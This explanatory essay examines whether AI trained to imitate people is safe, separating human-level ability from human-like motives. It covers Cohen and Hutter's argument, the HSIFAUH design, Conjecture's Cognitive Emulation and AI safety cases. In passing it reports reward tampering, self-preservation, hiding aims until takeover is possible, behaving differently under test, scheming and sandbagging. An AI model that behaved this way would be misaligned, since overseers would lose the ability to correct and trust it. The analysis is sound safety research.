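# Human-level ability and human-like motives in safety arguments for AI trained to imitate people

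## What are the two claims in "human-bounded"?

Imitation learning trains an AI system by example. A person performs a task many times, developers record what the person did and in what circumstances, and the system learns to do what that person would have done. The demonstrator is the person or group whose behaviour is recorded. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps what the system has observed so far to its next action. Much everyday machine learning works this way but isn't called imitation learning. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano observed in *How common is imitation?* (2016) that object recognition systems copy the people who label pictures, and that translation and transcription systems copy human translators and transcribers.

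Policies are usually probabilistic, because people are not perfectly regular. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a simulated travel agency. The demonstrator has three fussy clients, and whenever one of them wants a restaurant, she sends the booking team a yes or no on each of four features: plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local food and a photogenic setting. For one client she may ask for the star every time and for local food one night in three. She works by intuition and could not write these frequencies down, but an imitator has to reproduce them, because a client leaves if the pattern of recommendations is wrong. In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 time steps each, the imitator consulted the demonstrator about 487 times on average, and no client left.

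Large modern systems learn their policies by prediction. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) describes a network that receives a context from the historical record, such as the first half of a sentence, and outputs a probability for each possible next action. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to give more probability to the action the human took, and repeats this across the rest of the record. To run the finished system, developers sample an action from its predictions, carry it out and include the result in the next context. This procedure does not reward the network for doing better than the demonstrator, so an ideal imitator of a translator who misses one pun in ten would also miss one in ten.

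Today's leading language models are trained partly by imitation and partly by reinforcement learning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers first pre-train a language model on billions or trillions of examples, mostly of human writing. They then post-train it, partly through further imitation of selected examples and partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that people prefer or that pass a check, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. The report found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pre-training. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all current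 cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents that a mathematical penalty keeps close to a purely predictive "base policy". The base model is close to an imitation learner, but the finished model is something else, because part of its training rewarded success whether or not a human would have succeeded in that way. An argument based on imitation therefore applies to the finished model only to the extent that reinforcement learning has left the imitation intact.

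### Ability and motive

People who argue that an imitation learner would be safe often call it "human-bounded". The term can mean that the system is no more capable than people, or that it has only the motives people would have.

A system is capability-bounded if humans could bring about every outcome that it could. Let R(S, T) be the set of outcomes that system S could reach within a calendar period T if it tried, and R(H, T) the set that humans H could reach in the same period. The capability claim is that R(S, T) lies wholly inside R(H, T). What a system can reach depends on the actions available to it as well as on its intelligence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses "affordances" for the extent of a system's possible actions, and gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on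 the world. The same program can therefore reach more outcomes with internet access and a bank account than on an isolated machine. A claim that a system is "no more capable than humans" must also specify which humans, because one clerk, a company of ten thousand and the whole of humanity can reach very different outcomes.

A system is motivationally bounded if it is disposed to pursue only what the imitated humans would pursue in the same position, including a position of great power. If G(S, x) is what the system would pursue in position x, and G(D, x) is what the demonstrator would pursue there, the claim is that G(S, x) lies inside G(D, x) for every x. This claim is counterfactual, since it concerns what the system would pursue if it could reach more than it can now, and neither the system nor the demonstrator has ever occupied most of the positions it covers. The standard of comparison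 also changes from humans in general to the particular people in the training data, so a faithful copy of a cruel person is motivationally bounded.

History is poor evidence for telling ability and motive apart. Cohen and Hutter open their case that imitation learners are safe with the fact that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. Grilo (2024) shared an early version of the paper for discussion in a forum post named after it, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Matthew Barnett commented that nobody has taken control because nobody has been able to, and that this doesn't show whether anyone would. "Ability to" and "desire to", he wrote, "are very different features of the situation". The same problem applies to the training data, because a record of human conduct contains no example of a person with power over everyone, so the imitator has to extrapolate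 its policy for that position.

Neither claim implies the other, and each combination of the two has an example.

| | Pursues only what the imitated human would pursue | Pursues something no human would |
|---|---|---|
| **Can reach only what humans can** | A copy of an ordinary person, running at ordinary speed | A beginner's chess program that looks two moves ahead for checkmate |
| **Can reach more than humans can** | The same copy, running at 100 times human speed | A superhuman planner that acts only to keep its own reward signal at its maximum |

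Suppose the copy is of an accountant. At ordinary speed, it can do roughly what she could do from a desk, including some fraud if she were inclined to it, and it has the same motives she has. Running it at 100 times human speed doesn't change those motives, at least at first. It does let the copy do much more in the same time, so the system moves down a row in the table but stays in the same column.

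The chess program has a goal only in a thin sense: it searches for sequences of moves that end in mate, and unlike any human, it considers nothing else. It is harmless because it can act only on the board and plays badly even there, so its safety comes entirely from the row it is in. The superhuman planner lacks that protection. Bengio and colleagues describe "reward tampering", in which a system seizes the mechanism that rewards it and gives itself the maximum reward. Such a system would then have a reason to preserve itself and gather resources, so that nobody could stop the rewards. They cite a theoretical result that reward tampering, where feasible, is the optimal strategy for an agent that maximises reward.

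The phrase "human-bounded" makes it easiest to overlook an AI that has human-like motives but more than human ability. Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI that only imitates human goals and ways of thinking could still surpass humans in cognitive and executive ability, because its instances can run in parallel and exchange information at high bandwidth. They add that such abilities would be a serious danger even in an agent with only ordinary human moral flaws or an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation. Their argument is theoretical rather than experimental, but it shows that human-like motives don't limit an AI to human-level ability.

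### Steps and outcomes

The capability claim has two versions. A per-step bound holds when a human could have produced each action or thought. A per-outcome bound holds when humans could have reached the combined result of all the steps and all the copies in the same calendar time. The definition of "capability-bounded" above is the per-outcome version. Training by prediction is directed at the per-step version, since it compares the network with the demonstrator one action at a time.

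Suppose an engineer is improving a turbine. Each day she studies the last test result and changes one thing. Reaching a certain efficiency takes 20,000 changes, each of which depends on the result of the one before. At 250 working days a year, that would take her 80 years, which is longer than a career. A copy of her that works the same hours at 100 times human speed would finish in a little under ten months, provided the tests keep pace. She could have written any of the 20,000 entries in the copy's log herself. But humans could not have reached the same efficiency in that time, even with more engineers, because the changes have to be made one after another.

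The case is different when the work can be divided. Checking a million invoices in a month is also beyond one person, but a large firm can assign a thousand clerks to it, so a thousand copies of one clerk would do nothing that humans could not. The answer again depends on the choice of H, because the copies break the per-outcome bound if H is a single clerk but not if H is a large firm.

Even a proof that an imitator behaves like its demonstrator can leave this gap open. For the learner in the travel-agency simulation, a theorem by Cohen and colleagues puts an upper limit on the probability of an event when the imitator acts, if that event would have been unlikely had the demonstrator acted the whole time. This is stronger than a bound on single steps, because an "event" can be anything that happens over an entire history of actions and observations. But the theorem measures time in steps,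 which have no fixed length in hours. If an imitator takes 100 steps while a person takes one, the matching demonstrator is an imaginary person who has had 100 times as long, in surroundings that changed only a hundredth as much between steps. The theorem limits how far the imitator can depart from what she would have done, and with that much time she might have done a great deal.

### How the claims enter an estimate of risk

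An AI system that causes a catastrophe must have been able to cause it. The probability of a catastrophe therefore splits into two factors:

P(catastrophe) = P(able) × P(tries and succeeds, given able)

"Able" means that at least one course of action open to the system, given its skills, speed, copies and access, has a real chance of causing the catastrophe. "Tries" must include cases where the system has no malice towards people but causes the harm by pursuing some other goal, as in the scenarios that Bengio and colleagues discuss. The formula leaves out blunders, in which nothing the system pursues leads to the harm.

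The capability claim bears on the first factor and the motivational claim on the second. Both factors lie between zero and one, so their product cannot exceed the smaller of them. A safety argument can therefore rest on either factor alone. It can show that a system is almost certainly unable to cause a catastrophe, whatever its motives, or that it would almost certainly not try even if it were able, however capable it becomes.

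The fit is not automatic in either case. A per-step bound does little to limit the first factor, as the turbine example shows. A per-outcome bound limits it a lot if H is one ordinary person, but much less if H is all of humanity, which can cause some catastrophes on its own.

The second factor is conditional on "given able", which is easy to forget. A bank clerk may never have robbed the vault simply because he has no key. His clean record is evidence that he is unlikely to rob it this year, but much weaker evidence that he wouldn't rob it if he had the key. The second factor should be the chance that he would rob it if he had the key, because the first factor already accounts for his not having one. Using the clean record to estimate both factors counts the missing key twice.

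The mistake could be worse with AI than with clerks. Bengio and colleagues argue that a self-preserving system weaker than its overseers would do best to hide its aims and cooperate, and that any bargain with it would probably last only until it could take over. If so, a dangerous system would behave well while it was too weak to do otherwise. A milder version of the problem has already appeared in testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, which makes their behaviour in a test, where they can do no real harm, weaker evidence of how they would behave where they can. Most of those models were trained with reinforcement learning. For a pure imitator, the worry is less about concealment than about missing evidence, because, in Barnett's words, "we have zero data" on what a person would do with sudden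 dominion over everyone else.

Grilo accepted that this was true in a sense, but remained confident that the vast majority of people would not want human extinction even from such a position. Barnett was fairly confident of that too, though he called it an extrapolation. Grilo's main reply was that people gain power gradually and mostly lose interest in gaining more, so a good imitator would never come near total control. This argument is about motive, but it lowers P(able), because a system that does not seek power is less likely to end up with it. It does not change the second factor. Grilo granted that a random person who suddenly gained control over all of humanity would pose a significant risk of tyranny and oppression.

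## Which claim do the published arguments for imitating humans use?

Most people who recommend imitating humans rely on the motivational claim for safety and regard limited ability as a drawback. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for building AI agents that do what their users intend, argues that an agent that imitates aligned human behaviour well enough "should be aligned as well". But it also says that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, and that superhuman performance typically comes from executing human sequences of actions faster and more reliably. It gives this as a reason to expect other training methods to win out in the longer term. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which proposes using predictive models to forecast what people would write, likewise says that imitation would be safe because the system would produce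 only the outputs of safe humans. It says the "basic problem" with imitation is that nothing suggests the system would exceed the ability of the people it copies.

A developer who relies on human-like motives for safety has no reason to keep the AI's ability at human level, and some reason to raise it further. An early proposal by Michael Cohen, lead author of the travel-agency paper, tries to raise ability above that level.

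### A workforce of copies

In the 2019 forum post *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen asked whether people could create a "singleton", a single authority that can settle the most important questions for the whole world, just by running imitations of human policies on computers. He would also have accepted global coordination with "preventative policing". Either way, the purpose was to stop anyone from building an unfriendly artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with broad abilities at or above human level and goals that conflict with people's. His reasons for optimism were that the imitations could run much faster than a human thinks and that there could be very many of them.

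Both reasons are forms of acceleration. In the discussion below the post, Cohen agreed that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans optimally with unlimited computing power, would be much better than his imitator at a task such as phishing. His plan therefore had to rely on speed and numbers to make up for each imitation's lesser skill. If the whole fleet could achieve only what one household could in the same calendar time, it could not police the world. The plan therefore works only if the per-outcome bound fails, at least when H is the group of people who supplied the data.

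The safety of an AI trained to imitate people depends on what those people are like. Cohen wanted to collect data from "happy humans who earnestly try to follow instructions". A commenter asked whether imitations that manage other imitations might develop ambitions to take over the world. Cohen replied that the question was whether the real humans would try to do so when the system called them in to pick the action. He did not think training on well-adjusted people would end with everyone dead, however strange things became for them. He expected even imitations in charge of the world to pursue their aims lazily and with common sense, as people do.

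One of his reasons resembles a control argument, but it too rests on the motivational claim. He wrote that operators could keep control of the system through incentives, and that if humans could do the tasks and everyone was fairly happy, an imitation would have to be very different from a human to organise a rebellion. Incentives of this kind restrain only a system that responds to them as a contented employee would.

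A more recent forum post, *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, has the same two parts. The post argues that people can trust the AI because it faithfully simulates a human, and that the AI is useful because the simulation can run faster as technology advances, until it amounts to an "effectively superhuman alignment researcher".

### How HSIFAUH decides when to ask

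Cohen worked out a specific design in the comments and named it HSIFAUH ("Humans Stepping In For An Uncertain HSIFAUH"). Households do tasks at a computer, taking turns at the keyboard. What the computer shows them is an observation, and what they type is an action.

The system starts with a large collection of candidate programs. Each one is a complete guess at a household's policy and assigns a probability to each thing the household might type next. The system weights each candidate by how plausible it is, then averages the candidates' predictions using those weights.

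Before each action, the system calculates how much it would expect to learn by watching the humans take it. For every action they might take, it works out how far its weights would move, and it averages these movements using its current estimate of how likely each action is. In symbols, the expected information gain is

G = Σ m(a) × KL(weights after seeing a ‖ weights now)

where the sum runs over all possible actions a, m(a) is the probability that the mixture gives to a, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If G is above a threshold ε, the system hands the decision to the humans. It then updates its weights by Bayes' rule, which favours the candidates that gave the chosen action a high probability. If G is below ε, the system draws an action from its own mixture and carries it out. It does not update its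 weights afterwards, since its own action is no evidence about what the humans would do.

Suppose the household has to approve or refuse a certain type of payment. Candidate A gives a 90% chance of approval, candidate B gives 10%, and the two have equal weight. G is then about 0.53 bits, which is above a threshold of 0.05 bits, so the system asks the household. Two approvals in a row raise the odds on A to 81 to 1 and lower G to about 0.03 bits, so the system now decides for itself and approves about nine payments in ten. If both candidates had given a 50% chance from the start, G would have been zero. The system would have approved or refused at random without asking, because the household's answers could not have helped it choose between the candidates.

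Cohen pointed out that whenever G is below ε, the divergence between the humans' true policy and the mixture is below ε divided by the weight of the true candidate. If ε is 0.05 bits and the true candidate has half the weight, the divergence is below 0.1 bits and the imitation is good. If the true candidate has only a thousandth of the weight, the limit is 50 bits, which allows almost any error. The system can therefore act confidently and wrongly when a few wrong candidates hold nearly all the weight and agree.

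Another problem raised in the discussion was consistency. If the system drew a new candidate for each action, it might say that the weather was good in one reply and bad in the next. Cohen proposed drawing one candidate and keeping it until the next human decision, although the system could still contradict afterward what it had said before that decision. He also extended the design to many households by putting an identifying number before each household's observations. The system can then learn from all of them, and an operator can choose whom to imitate by supplying the right number.

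These mechanisms all help the system copy people faithfully. They keep it from acting when the candidates still disagree about what the humans would do, which helps carry over whatever motives the humans' conduct expresses. They do not limit what many copies could achieve together, apart from the practical difficulty the commenter raised, that real people cannot keep up with everything a fast copy sees.

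### Cohen and Hutter's simple argument

In November 2025 the journal AI Magazine published the article by Cohen and Hutter that defends imitation learners against the charge that they could cause human extinction. Most of it answers six arguments that other people had made, chiefly about hidden goals that might arise inside the learner. Before those replies comes a short positive argument. In the manuscript that circulated from 2024, it runs as follows:

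1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who did gain it would accept human extinction.
3. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.
4. So an advanced imitation learner will probably not gain total control and then cause or allow extinction, because that would make it an extremely poor imitation on both counts.

The second premise concerns motive, since it is a claim about what people would do if they had total control.

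The first premise is open to Barnett's objection, because two hypotheses would explain it. Perhaps one person in ten would seize control of humanity if offered the chance, but nobody has ever had the chance. Or perhaps some people have had the chance, and none of them wanted to take it. Both hypotheses predict zero takeovers equally well, so by Bayes' rule a record without takeovers, however long, does not change the odds between them. It counts only against a third hypothesis, that many people were both able and willing to seize control.

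Whether people could not or would not take over the world makes no difference while an imitator has only an ordinary person's tools and time, since a good copy of someone who cannot take over will not do so either. It makes a large difference once the copy has powers that no person has had. If "could not" is right and developers copy people at random, about one copy in ten would seize control when it became possible, compared with none if "would not" is right. Lack of ability or opportunity is much more likely to be the explanation for most of history, since it is hard to name anyone who had a workable plan for ruling every other human and decided against it.

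In his comments, Barnett agreed with the article that imitation learning was probably safe, but mainly because he doubted that it would give AI systems godlike powers. He had less faith in people's restraint. He said he would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would take ten trillion dollars without the broad consent of others, if they could get it and spend it. That figure is a guess, and he offered no survey or experiment to support it. He also warned that relying solely on a system's weakness seemed unsound in the long run, because almost any AI proposal can be made safe by keeping the system weak.

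The first premise matters more for tyranny than for extinction. If acceleration makes total control possible for an imitator, the argument against extinction loses its first premise but keeps its second, which is plausible because people who rule the world would mostly want there to be people in it. The second premise does not rule out tyranny, because someone can reject extinction and still want to rule. A similar argument against AI tyranny would rest only on the historical record, which does not show whether people would refrain if they could take total control.

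Cohen's multi-household design samples a group from the training data and acts like that group for a while. Even if very few groups would accept extinction from a position of total control, say one in 10,000, an accurate system will sample such a group at roughly that rate. Cohen and Hutter conclude only that imitation is "probably" safe, so they need only assume that the typical imitator is safe. Someone who plans to run a million independently sampled imitations and give each of them great power needs a much stronger premise.

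The word "imitation" also raises a difficulty. Cohen and Hutter hold that a system which took total control would be easy to tell apart from any human. That is true of the outcome, but, as with the turbine engineer's log, each step towards it might be hard to tell apart from a human's. The article's argument therefore requires either a per-outcome bound or a separate reason to think that people would stop before taking total control.

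Cohen's 2019 post is hard to reconcile with the first premise of the later argument. He hoped that imitations might form a singleton, which comes close to total control over humanity. By that premise, the plan's success would be evidence that the imitations were bad ones. The two positions are compatible only if the fleet takes power at its operators' request and remains safe because of its motives. In that case safety depends entirely on the second premise, and the first describes conditions that the plan was meant to end.

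One of the six replies does depend directly on the capability claim. It addresses a scenario in which a system comes to believe it is writing the story of a superintelligence and continues the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter respond that the system would be imitating a human author, who does not know how to take over the world and so could not write a plan that works. Because this reply relies on the author's limited ability, it holds whatever the character in the story wants. It would need re-examination for a system that could spend a thousand subjective years drafting, testing and revising the plan.

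### What the imitation theorem guarantees

Cohen and colleagues' *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, the paper with the travel agency, compares the imitator with its demonstrator mathematically instead of appealing to history. Its learner resembles HSIFAUH but uses a more cautious rule for deciding when to act.

The learner gives each candidate model of the demonstrator a weight and ranks the models by weight. It keeps a "top set" of every model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all the models ranked at or above it. With a very small α, even models that the evidence has nearly ruled out stay in. The learner then takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it. Because the models disagree, these minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, the learner asks the demonstrator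 to choose.

One run of the simulation shows how strict this is. After 1,000 steps, the demonstrator's true probability of requesting one combination for her second client (a Michelin star and a photogenic setting, without many vegetarian dishes or unfamiliar local food) was 2 in 9. A rival model with about one four-millionth of the true model's weight assigned it a probability of 1 in 9, and the learner used that lower figure. Under Cohen's earlier rule, a model with so little weight would have had almost no influence, but here it can halve the chance that the learner takes the action unaided.

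This caution works as long as the true model stays in the top set, because the lowest probability that any model in the set gives an action then can't exceed the demonstrator's own. Counting the times when the learner asks her and she picks the action herself, the action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times what it would have been with her in charge, so the learner never does anything she would never do. As the models' predictions converge, θ shrinks and the learner's behaviour approaches hers.

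The main theorem turns this into a bound on whole histories. Let B be any bad event that can occur within t steps, and let p be its probability when the demonstrator acts the whole time. Let E be the condition that the true model never drops out of the top set. Then

P(B and E, with the imitator acting) ≤ t²s / [log(t²s / 27p) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / 3p^(1/3))]³

where s = N(24/w + 12)/α³, N is the number of possible actions, and w is the weight that the learner gave the true model before it had seen anything. As p approaches zero, the bracket grows without limit, so the bound approaches zero as well. E itself is very likely if α is small enough, since the chance that it fails is at most α/w. In the travel-agency example, with about half a million models of equal starting weight and α at one part in a hundred trillion, that chance is at most about 1 in 190 million.

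The rate is poor, however. For the same example over its 32,768 steps, the right-hand side falls below 1 only if p is so small that writing it out would take more than ten billion billion zeros after the decimal point. For any more likely event, the formula gives an upper limit above 1, which tells us nothing about a probability. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α "unfortunate" and are unsure whether it can be improved. They suggest first training the learner on a run of consecutive human decisions, which would usually raise w a great deal. In the simulation, no client left, a far better result than the formula guarantees. The theorem shows that rare events stay rare in the limit, but it does not give a figure that a developer could put into a safety case.

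It also needs four assumptions. One of the candidate models must be exactly right about the demonstrator, though Cohen and colleagues concede that a computational model and a real person will always differ somewhat. The developer must set α well below w without knowing w, and the paper offers no general guidance on estimating w. The demonstrator must be available whenever the learner asks. The situation must also be "fair", which means that neither the world nor the demonstrator reacts differently depending on who chose an action. A supplier who bargains harder with software than with people would violate this assumption, as would a regulator who forbids machines from doing something people may do.

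Even if all the assumptions hold, p depends on both ability and motive. Suppose a firm trains an imitator on a junior trader whose account can't put more than $10,000 at risk, and let B be the loss of $1 billion in a day. Then p is practically zero, perhaps because she is careful, or perhaps because she is reckless but her account is too small for it to matter. The theorem's bound depends only on p, so it is the same in both cases.

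The firm now gives the imitator an account with a limit of $2 billion. The theorem still applies, but the environment is new, so p is now the probability that the trader herself would lose $1 billion with that account. If p was low before because she was cautious, it may still be low, but if it was low because of the old limit, it may now be large. The firm has never seen her trade at that scale. A learner whose models disagreed in this new situation would ask her what to do, and if she gambled, it would correctly imitate her by learning to gamble.

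So the theorem shows that the imitator's conduct stays close to that of a demonstrator who, in the same surroundings, would rarely have caused the event, whether she was unable to cause it, unwilling, or both. It does not show that the imitator's motives are good, and it places no independent limit on what the imitator could do with more power. To use the theorem for a more powerful system, a developer must first show that the demonstrator would behave well with that power, which is again the motivational claim.

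Nobody has yet built a leading language model this way, so none has the cautious learner's guarantee. Cohen and colleagues, in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, call it an open question how to approximate that learner with a practical amount of computation. They want an approximation because it could serve as the base policy for reinforcement learning. If the demonstrators never attempt some harmful act, a penalty that keeps a superhuman planner close to a faithful cautious imitator could stop the planner from attempting it too.

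### Conjecture's plan to limit ability

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) relies on the capability claim more than any other published proposal. Conjecture, an AI company, set out to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs", which it believed to be a far simpler step. It called such a system a CoEm and wanted it to be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Developers would assemble a CoEm from parts that each reproduce a piece of human reasoning, using neural networks or ordinary code as the task required. A CoEm would not strictly be an imitation learner, because developers would not create it by training one large network to predict what people do.

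Conjecture planned to keep its systems within the human range of ability by understanding how they worked. It used the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing how, which covers most of modern machine learning. Its engineers would use as little Magic as they could and keep track of where they used it, so that they could tell in advance whether a system would leave the human range. With GPT-3, by contrast, people discovered many capabilities only long after its release. Conjecture did not expect ordinary training on human text to keep a model within that range, and Bengio and colleagues give a reason to agree. Developers train on nearly all sources of writing, so the resulting model is not a copy of any single person.

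Conjecture argues that a human range of ability would be safe because laws and regulations rest on the assumption that the actors they govern have roughly human capabilities. A machine within that range would not break this assumption. As a test, Conjecture proposed that one should be able to replace the people in any arrangement with CoEms without drastically changing how the arrangement behaves.

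In the same post, Conjecture describes emotions, values and desires as "mostly contingent" and expects that engineers can largely leave them out, so that a careful user can direct the system to many different tasks. It grants that a malicious or negligent user could still do great damage. But leaving out human motives also weakens the appeal to institutions, because human-level ability does not by itself make a system safe "for the same reasons" that people are safe. A footnote in the proposal lists emotional, cultural and self-preservational constraints among the things that social and legal arrangements take for granted. People obey the law against fraud partly because they dread prison and disgrace. An accountant with no such feelings would have the same skills as her colleagues but fewer reasons to be honest, and replacing one of them with her could greatly change how the firm behaves.

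Acceleration is the other weak point. Conjecture hoped that CoEms would speed up alignment research "vastly", but the proposal does not limit how fast they may run or how many copies there may be. Ten thousand fast CoEms could stay within the per-step bound and still exceed the per-outcome bound, and existing law was designed for neither such a workforce nor a single superhuman machine. Cohen could let the combined power of his imitations grow because he relied on their motives. Conjecture does not rely on motives, so its proposal would need an explicit cap on speed and numbers if it were to deliver the hoped-for acceleration.

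The 2023 post withheld most technical details, on the ground that other developers were racing to build systems as general and powerful as possible. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*, a later page for prospective users, describes a more modest approach of training language models for specific, predictable tasks, using them sparingly as components, and automating real workflows step by step. At the end of 2024, Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour of Conjecture published *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (2024), a plan for 2025 and beyond. Cognitive Emulation, a system with predictably bounded abilities, was still the last of its five phases, after basic infrastructure, a language for controlling AI computation, and two stages of scaling up. In the same month, Conjecture published tutorials on how to build a simple text game and a small web app with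 Tactics, its tool for writing AI software.

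## What do inability and control arguments need?

Conjecture hoped to design systems whose abilities would stay within the human range, but most developers build a system first and then find out what it can do. They can present the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Six British industries already rely on safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to advanced AI. The developer describes everything it intends to run, including the models, the surrounding software and the people who supervise them. It then lists the outcomes it considers unacceptable and argues that the probability of a catastrophe over a fixed period is below some limit, such as 0.1%.

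Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds and illustrate them with a robber who might steal a diamond.

| Argument | Why the diamond is safe | What must be true about ability | What must be true about motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | The system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting | Nothing |
| Control | The robber is in jail | The system could not get past the safeguards | Nothing about the system, but any AI that guards it must be trustworthy |
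| Trustworthiness | The robber does not steal | Nothing | The system would not cause the harm even if it could |
| Deference | The head of the security firm says it is safe | An AI adviser judges safety at least as well as people do | The adviser gives its honest judgement |

They expect developers to move down this list as systems become more powerful. They mention human imitation under trustworthiness, as one of several properties that could make a system safe, and cite Cohen and Hutter. In their taxonomy, then, imitating people is a reason to expect good conduct from a system that could do harm, not a reason to think the system is weak.

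Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, deal with a narrower danger. A system schemes, in their sense, if it pursues goals its developers did not intend, hides them and plans strategically to achieve them. They split the risk into three factors:

P(scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, given that it can) × P(causes the outcome, given that it will scheme)

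A developer can argue that the first factor is low because the system cannot reason in the way that scheming requires. The last factor may be low because the system is too weak to do the damage even if nobody restrains it, or because safeguards would stop it. Balesni and colleagues give the middle factor, motive, only a supporting role because they think the science of alignment is too young to be the main basis of a safety case. Clymer and colleagues also think that trustworthiness arguments for advanced systems will probably need fundamental research advances, but they treat trustworthiness as a separate category. They also include deference, which has no counterpart in the paper on scheming.

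Human-level ability does not help a developer argue from the first of the three factors. To count as capable of scheming, a system with a goal and a strong reason to scheme must be able to notice that someone with opposing goals oversees it, and then play along for a while, evade the oversight or try to change the overseer's mind. Most adults can do all of this. For example, an employee who thinks a new rule is silly might follow it only when the manager is in the building. A faithful imitator of people would therefore be able to scheme too, so its developer would have to argue from one of the other factors.

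### What an inability argument has to show

Let C be the set of catastrophes on the developer's list. An inability argument has to show that R(S, T), the outcomes that system S could reach in period T, contains nothing from C, or that the chance that it does is very small. The capability claim, that R(S, T) lies inside R(H, T), is enough only if the humans H could not cause anything in C either. That depends on who is in H, since government laboratories have developed biological weapons but a single clerk could not. A system can also pass without being human-bounded. For example, a chess engine that beats every grandmaster reaches non-catastrophic outcomes that no human can.

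S has to be the whole system that the developer runs, including its tools, its speed and all its copies. Clymer and colleagues also require that the system be unable to cause the harm even on unmonitored servers with a lot of computing power, or after someone has published it with every restriction removed. If a thief could plausibly steal the model and run 10,000 copies, the argument has to show that 10,000 copies could not cause the harm.

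A test of a single copy can therefore be badly misleading. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding at some harmful task on each independent attempt, an evaluator who runs 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no success. If each attempt would take a person a day, one copy working at human speed and trying every day has about a 3.6% chance of succeeding at least once in a year. Ten thousand copies at 100 times human speed would make a million attempts a day, with about 100 expected successes. Real attempts are not independent, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same way, so the number could be much lower. It could also be higher if copies help one another. Balesni and colleagues warn that some abilities may appear only when a system is widely used and interacts with millions of people and other AI systems.

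An inability argument does not depend on the system's motives. Clymer and colleagues describe a test in which a red team, a group that looks for ways to cause harm, first lists the strategies that a system or its users might pursue. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for steps in those strategies. For example, to learn whether a system could support itself on the internet, they might check whether it can open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Finally, engineers train the system to do the proxy tasks and see whether it still fails. This training supplies any inclination the system lacked, so the result should be the same whether the system imitates an honest person or a thief.

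### Why "trained on human behaviour" is weaker than a test

A developer can sometimes establish inability without a test. Balesni and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early language model. We know from its design and training data that it cannot process audio. They add that as systems become more autonomous, it becomes harder to argue that a system cannot do something because it lacks the tools, since it might acquire them by itself.

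Saying that a model learned from people rules out much less than saying that it has no way to take in sound. People have written computer viruses, run frauds and designed weapons, and the training data includes accounts of much of this. Describing a model as having learned from people also omits the reinforcement learning that leading models receive after imitation, and the tools and supporting software that users run them with. Clymer and colleagues call such software scaffolding and note that advances in it have substantially raised the effective abilities of language models. A direct test can include all of these.

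The test itself depends on several assumptions. Balesni and colleagues describe four steps. Evaluators map the abilities that could lead to harm and how they depend on one another, design tasks that measure them, run the tasks, and combine the results into a probability that the system has the dangerous ability. The map must be complete, although there is no agreed method for checking this. The tasks must cover the map and be realistic enough to predict what the system would do in use. Most importantly, the test must elicit something close to the system's best performance, because an inability argument is about what the system could do, which may be more than it did on an ordinary test.

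Getting the best out of a system usually means giving it good scaffolding, correcting its mistakes over many rounds and fine-tuning it, which is extra training on examples of the task. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues called fine-tuning on demonstrations, such as a red team's own attempts at the task, the "gold standard" for inability arguments. But Balesni and colleagues point out that the demonstrations must come from a source at least as capable as the system would be if it tried. This is a problem when testing whether a system exceeds human ability. If the system is already better than the experts, training it on their solutions may only measure how well it copies them.

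Their example is a model that could solve hard physics problems either by deriving an exact answer or by writing a simulation. If all the demonstrations show derivations, the model will use simulations less often, and evaluators will underrate it if simulation was its stronger method. A model may therefore score within the human range because its demonstrations were limited to what humans can do. Reinforcement learning does not have this limit, since it can reward methods that no demonstrator used. But Clymer and colleagues regard a failure after reinforcement learning as weaker evidence of inability, because it does not directly encourage a system to explore intelligently.

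A system might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could respond by showing that the system lacks the skill to sandbag, by monitoring it for signs of the intention, or by training it in a way that makes sandbagging difficult. Showing that the system lacks the skill becomes circular when the test is meant to measure the same skills that sandbagging requires. Balesni and colleagues describe preventing sandbagging as an open research problem.

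A pure imitator can underperform without intending to. If the context reads like a beginner's homework, a good imitator will write what a beginner would write, including the errors. The evaluator therefore has to supply a context in which the most able demonstrator would be trying hard. Otherwise the test measures the ability of a typical person in the data, and a malicious user may later elicit the ability of the best one.

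Even a sound result can become outdated, because a system may learn from its users or someone may invent better scaffolding. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a margin of safety, which evaluators can measure with easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model fails even at those, a modest improvement is unlikely to make it dangerous. They rate these tests as practical and able to provide strong evidence, but poorly suited to powerful systems. They reason that a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

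### Where inability claims stood in late 2026

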